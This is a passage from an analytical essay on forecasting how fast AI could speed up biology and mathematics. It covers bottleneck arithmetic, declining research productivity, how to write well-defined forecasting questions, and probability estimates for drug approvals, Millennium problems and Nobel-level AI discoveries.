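He expects these limits to restrict progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for example by designing better experiments. His main evidence is that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, often made by the same few people and often long after they first became possible. Biologists found the CRISPR repeats in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool, a delay that more insight would have shortened if a lack of insight was the cause.

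But this example relies on hindsight. Biologists in 1987 had thousands of odd observations to choose from and no way to know that this one would matter. They also needed cheap DNA sequencing to see that the spacers between the repeats came from viruses, because they could not have worked out the sequences by reasoning alone.

Amodei's answer on clinical trials is stronger. He argues that they are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. Testing a drug that works twice as well takes only a quarter as many patients, but doctors still have to follow those patients long enough to see whether the benefit lasts.

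Nobody can score the forecast yet, because its five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, and people disagree about whether it has. Scoring it would also require a way to measure a year of progress in biology.

### The bottleneck formula

Amodei's forecast amounts to making biology about ten times faster. The slow parts of research limit such gains, as they do in AI research. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only

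1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does half the work ten times faster, a one-year project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, a speedup of only 1.8 times. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 years, a speedup of 5.3 times.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
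| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Even if AI does its part of a project instantly, the whole project can't go ten times faster unless that part would otherwise take at least 90% of the time. For the lung drug rentosertib, AI sped up only about 14% of the expected path to approval, so the whole path can be at most about 1.2 times faster.

The formula describes how long one project takes, but Amodei is talking about the progress of a whole field. A company can run many trials at once. If AI doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, patients would get twice as many new drugs even if no trial got shorter. AI might also remove a step, which would shorten a project more than speeding that step up. These are the best reasons to think the formula is too pessimistic about biology, but they require AI to be good at predicting which drugs will work.

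### Ideas that get harder to find

Faster research can also run into a shortage of easy discoveries. In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with its results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the usual pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years.

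Suppose this happens because each discovery makes the next one harder. A field that moves ten times as fast will then also use up its easier discoveries ten times as fast. If research effort jumps to k times its present level and stays there for t years, the total progress, measured in years at the old pace, is

18.8 × ln(1 + k × t / 18.8),

where 18.8 is 13 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Ten times the effort for ten years gives about 35 years of progress, well short of a century. To get 100 years of progress in ten, the effort would have to be nearly 400 times today's.

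That is less absurd for AI than for people. OpenAI estimated in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about 40-fold a year. If this continued, the same money would buy 400 times as much reasoning in about 20 months. But it wouldn't buy 400 times as many laboratories, so the bottleneck formula would still apply.

The 13-year figure describes a whole economy, and the figure for biology could be better or worse. It also measures human researchers. Many of the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 had become very hard for people, who must spend years learning a field before they can add to it. A model that has already learned most of the literature may find some neglected combinations of ideas easy, but it may use those up too.

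### Writing a question that has an answer

Much of the disagreement about forecasts comes from questions that don't define success. Tao illustrates this with a deliberately vague statement that "some" AI tools will accomplish "some" research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and at some success rate. Two people can agree with that statement and expect very different futures. A forecaster needs to specify the conditions for discovery on demand (the result, the judge, the success rate and the cost) and the amount of human help.

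Good Judgment Open's *How many novel drug candidates will Insilico Medicine have announced* (2025) defined its result well, specifying the company, trial phase, regulator and deadline of 30 September 2025. The Phase 3 trial of Insilico's rentosertib dosed its first patient about a year after that deadline.

Choosing a good judge for a forecast is hard. Another play-money market, *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system*, asked whether such a drug would pass a Phase 1 trial by the end of 2025. Its creator defined a "significant contribution", but accepted an official statement from the drug's developer as proof of one. The market resolved to yes. An independent judge would be better, because a developer has an interest in saying that its AI was important.

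An expert's help can change what a model achieves. According to Quanta Magazine, the Riemann proof probably needed Levent Alpöge's expertise, so it should not count toward a forecast about AI working alone.

The remaining two blanks are the success rate and the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom's test is a good model for both because it had a fixed list of 68 Erdős problems and a fixed budget. They put the expected cost at roughly $10,000 per solved problem. The cost of even a finished project is hard to estimate without an agreed price. Simon Willison's price for the tokens used on Navier–Stokes implies about $6.5 million, while *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate of about $22 million for the same run.

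#### A worked example

"Will AI soon make Nobel-level discoveries in biology?" fails on all five counts. The Nobel committees are also poor judges for a forecast because they often wait decades to recognize a discovery. A more useful question would be whether AI can work out what unknown gene systems do, such as the one Claude found in phages.

| Part | Rewritten question |
|---|---|
| Result | An outside group publishes a list of ten gene systems with unknown functions on 1 March 2027. By the end of 2029, does AI correctly identify the function of enough of them? |
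| Judge | A majority of five biologists, named in advance and with no ties to an AI company, must find that experiments confirm the function. |
| Human help | One prompt of up to 500 words per system. Technicians run the experiments the model requests and suggest none themselves. |
| Success rate | At least three of the ten, with every system counted. |
| Cost | Up to $20,000 per system for a publicly available model at list price, and up to $500,000 for laboratory work. |

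Laboratories that already study these systems should also deposit sealed descriptions of what they know before the test begins. The judges could then tell whether AI had found something new and avoid a dispute like the one over who first saw the phage repeats.

Small changes to the question can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about AI. If a model has an independent 20% chance of success on each of ten systems, it has a 32% chance of at least three successes and an 89% chance of at least one. The rewritten question also covers less than the original, because finding a system's function might not be a Nobel-level discovery. Some narrowing is unavoidable if people want an answer within three years.

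When no objective test exists, forecasters can predict what a group of experts will think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would call each limitation serious at the end of 2030. The median expert forecast was 55% for weaknesses in models' knowledge of their own limits and ability to keep learning, and 50% for weaknesses in their ability to generalise. An expert panel could judge the importance of a discovery in the same way, years before a Nobel committee would.

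### Forecasts for questions that are still open

Three Millennium problems and half of another remain unsolved. One is P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The others are the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills mass gap. In June 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered that question, which requires AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

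A reasonable estimate now is a 70% chance that at least one of the remaining problems will have a computer-checked solution by the end of 2027. AI solved two and a half in about three months, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution on the day of the Riemann proof. The estimate isn't higher because OpenAI's agents already made a serious attempt at all the open problems in September and did not solve the ones that remain.

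LEAP's experts predicted in 2025 that AI-discovered products would account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040, and the public expected 15%. The forecasts differ partly because respondents disagreed about what "AI-discovered" means. Some would count drugs whose discovery involved minor use of older statistical software.

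A narrower question is whether any major regulator will approve a drug by the end of 2030 if AI both chose its target and helped design its molecule. Rentosertib is the leading candidate. About 58% of drugs that enter Phase 3 reach an application, and regulators approve roughly nine in ten of those, so a drug entering Phase 3 has about a 52% chance of approval. Rentosertib's investigators expect approval in 2029 or 2030 only if things go well, so its chance of meeting the deadline is perhaps 35%. Other candidates might raise the chance of at least one approval to 40%. Better AI would barely change this estimate, since any drug approved by 2030 is probably in trials already.

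Nobel-level discoveries are the hardest to forecast. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for building AlphaFold, not for a discovery the system made by itself. The biologist Hiroaki Kitano has proposed a more demanding goal, an AI that makes Nobel-worthy discoveries largely by itself by 2050. A 25% chance by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2035 seem reasonable for a discovery where AI supplies the central idea, experiments confirm it, and a panel of past laureates judges it to be at the level of a Nobel Prize. These numbers have much less support than the drug estimate. LEAP's median expert, who in spring 2026 did not expect AI to match top professionals at nearly all non-physical work until about 2050, might well give lower ones.
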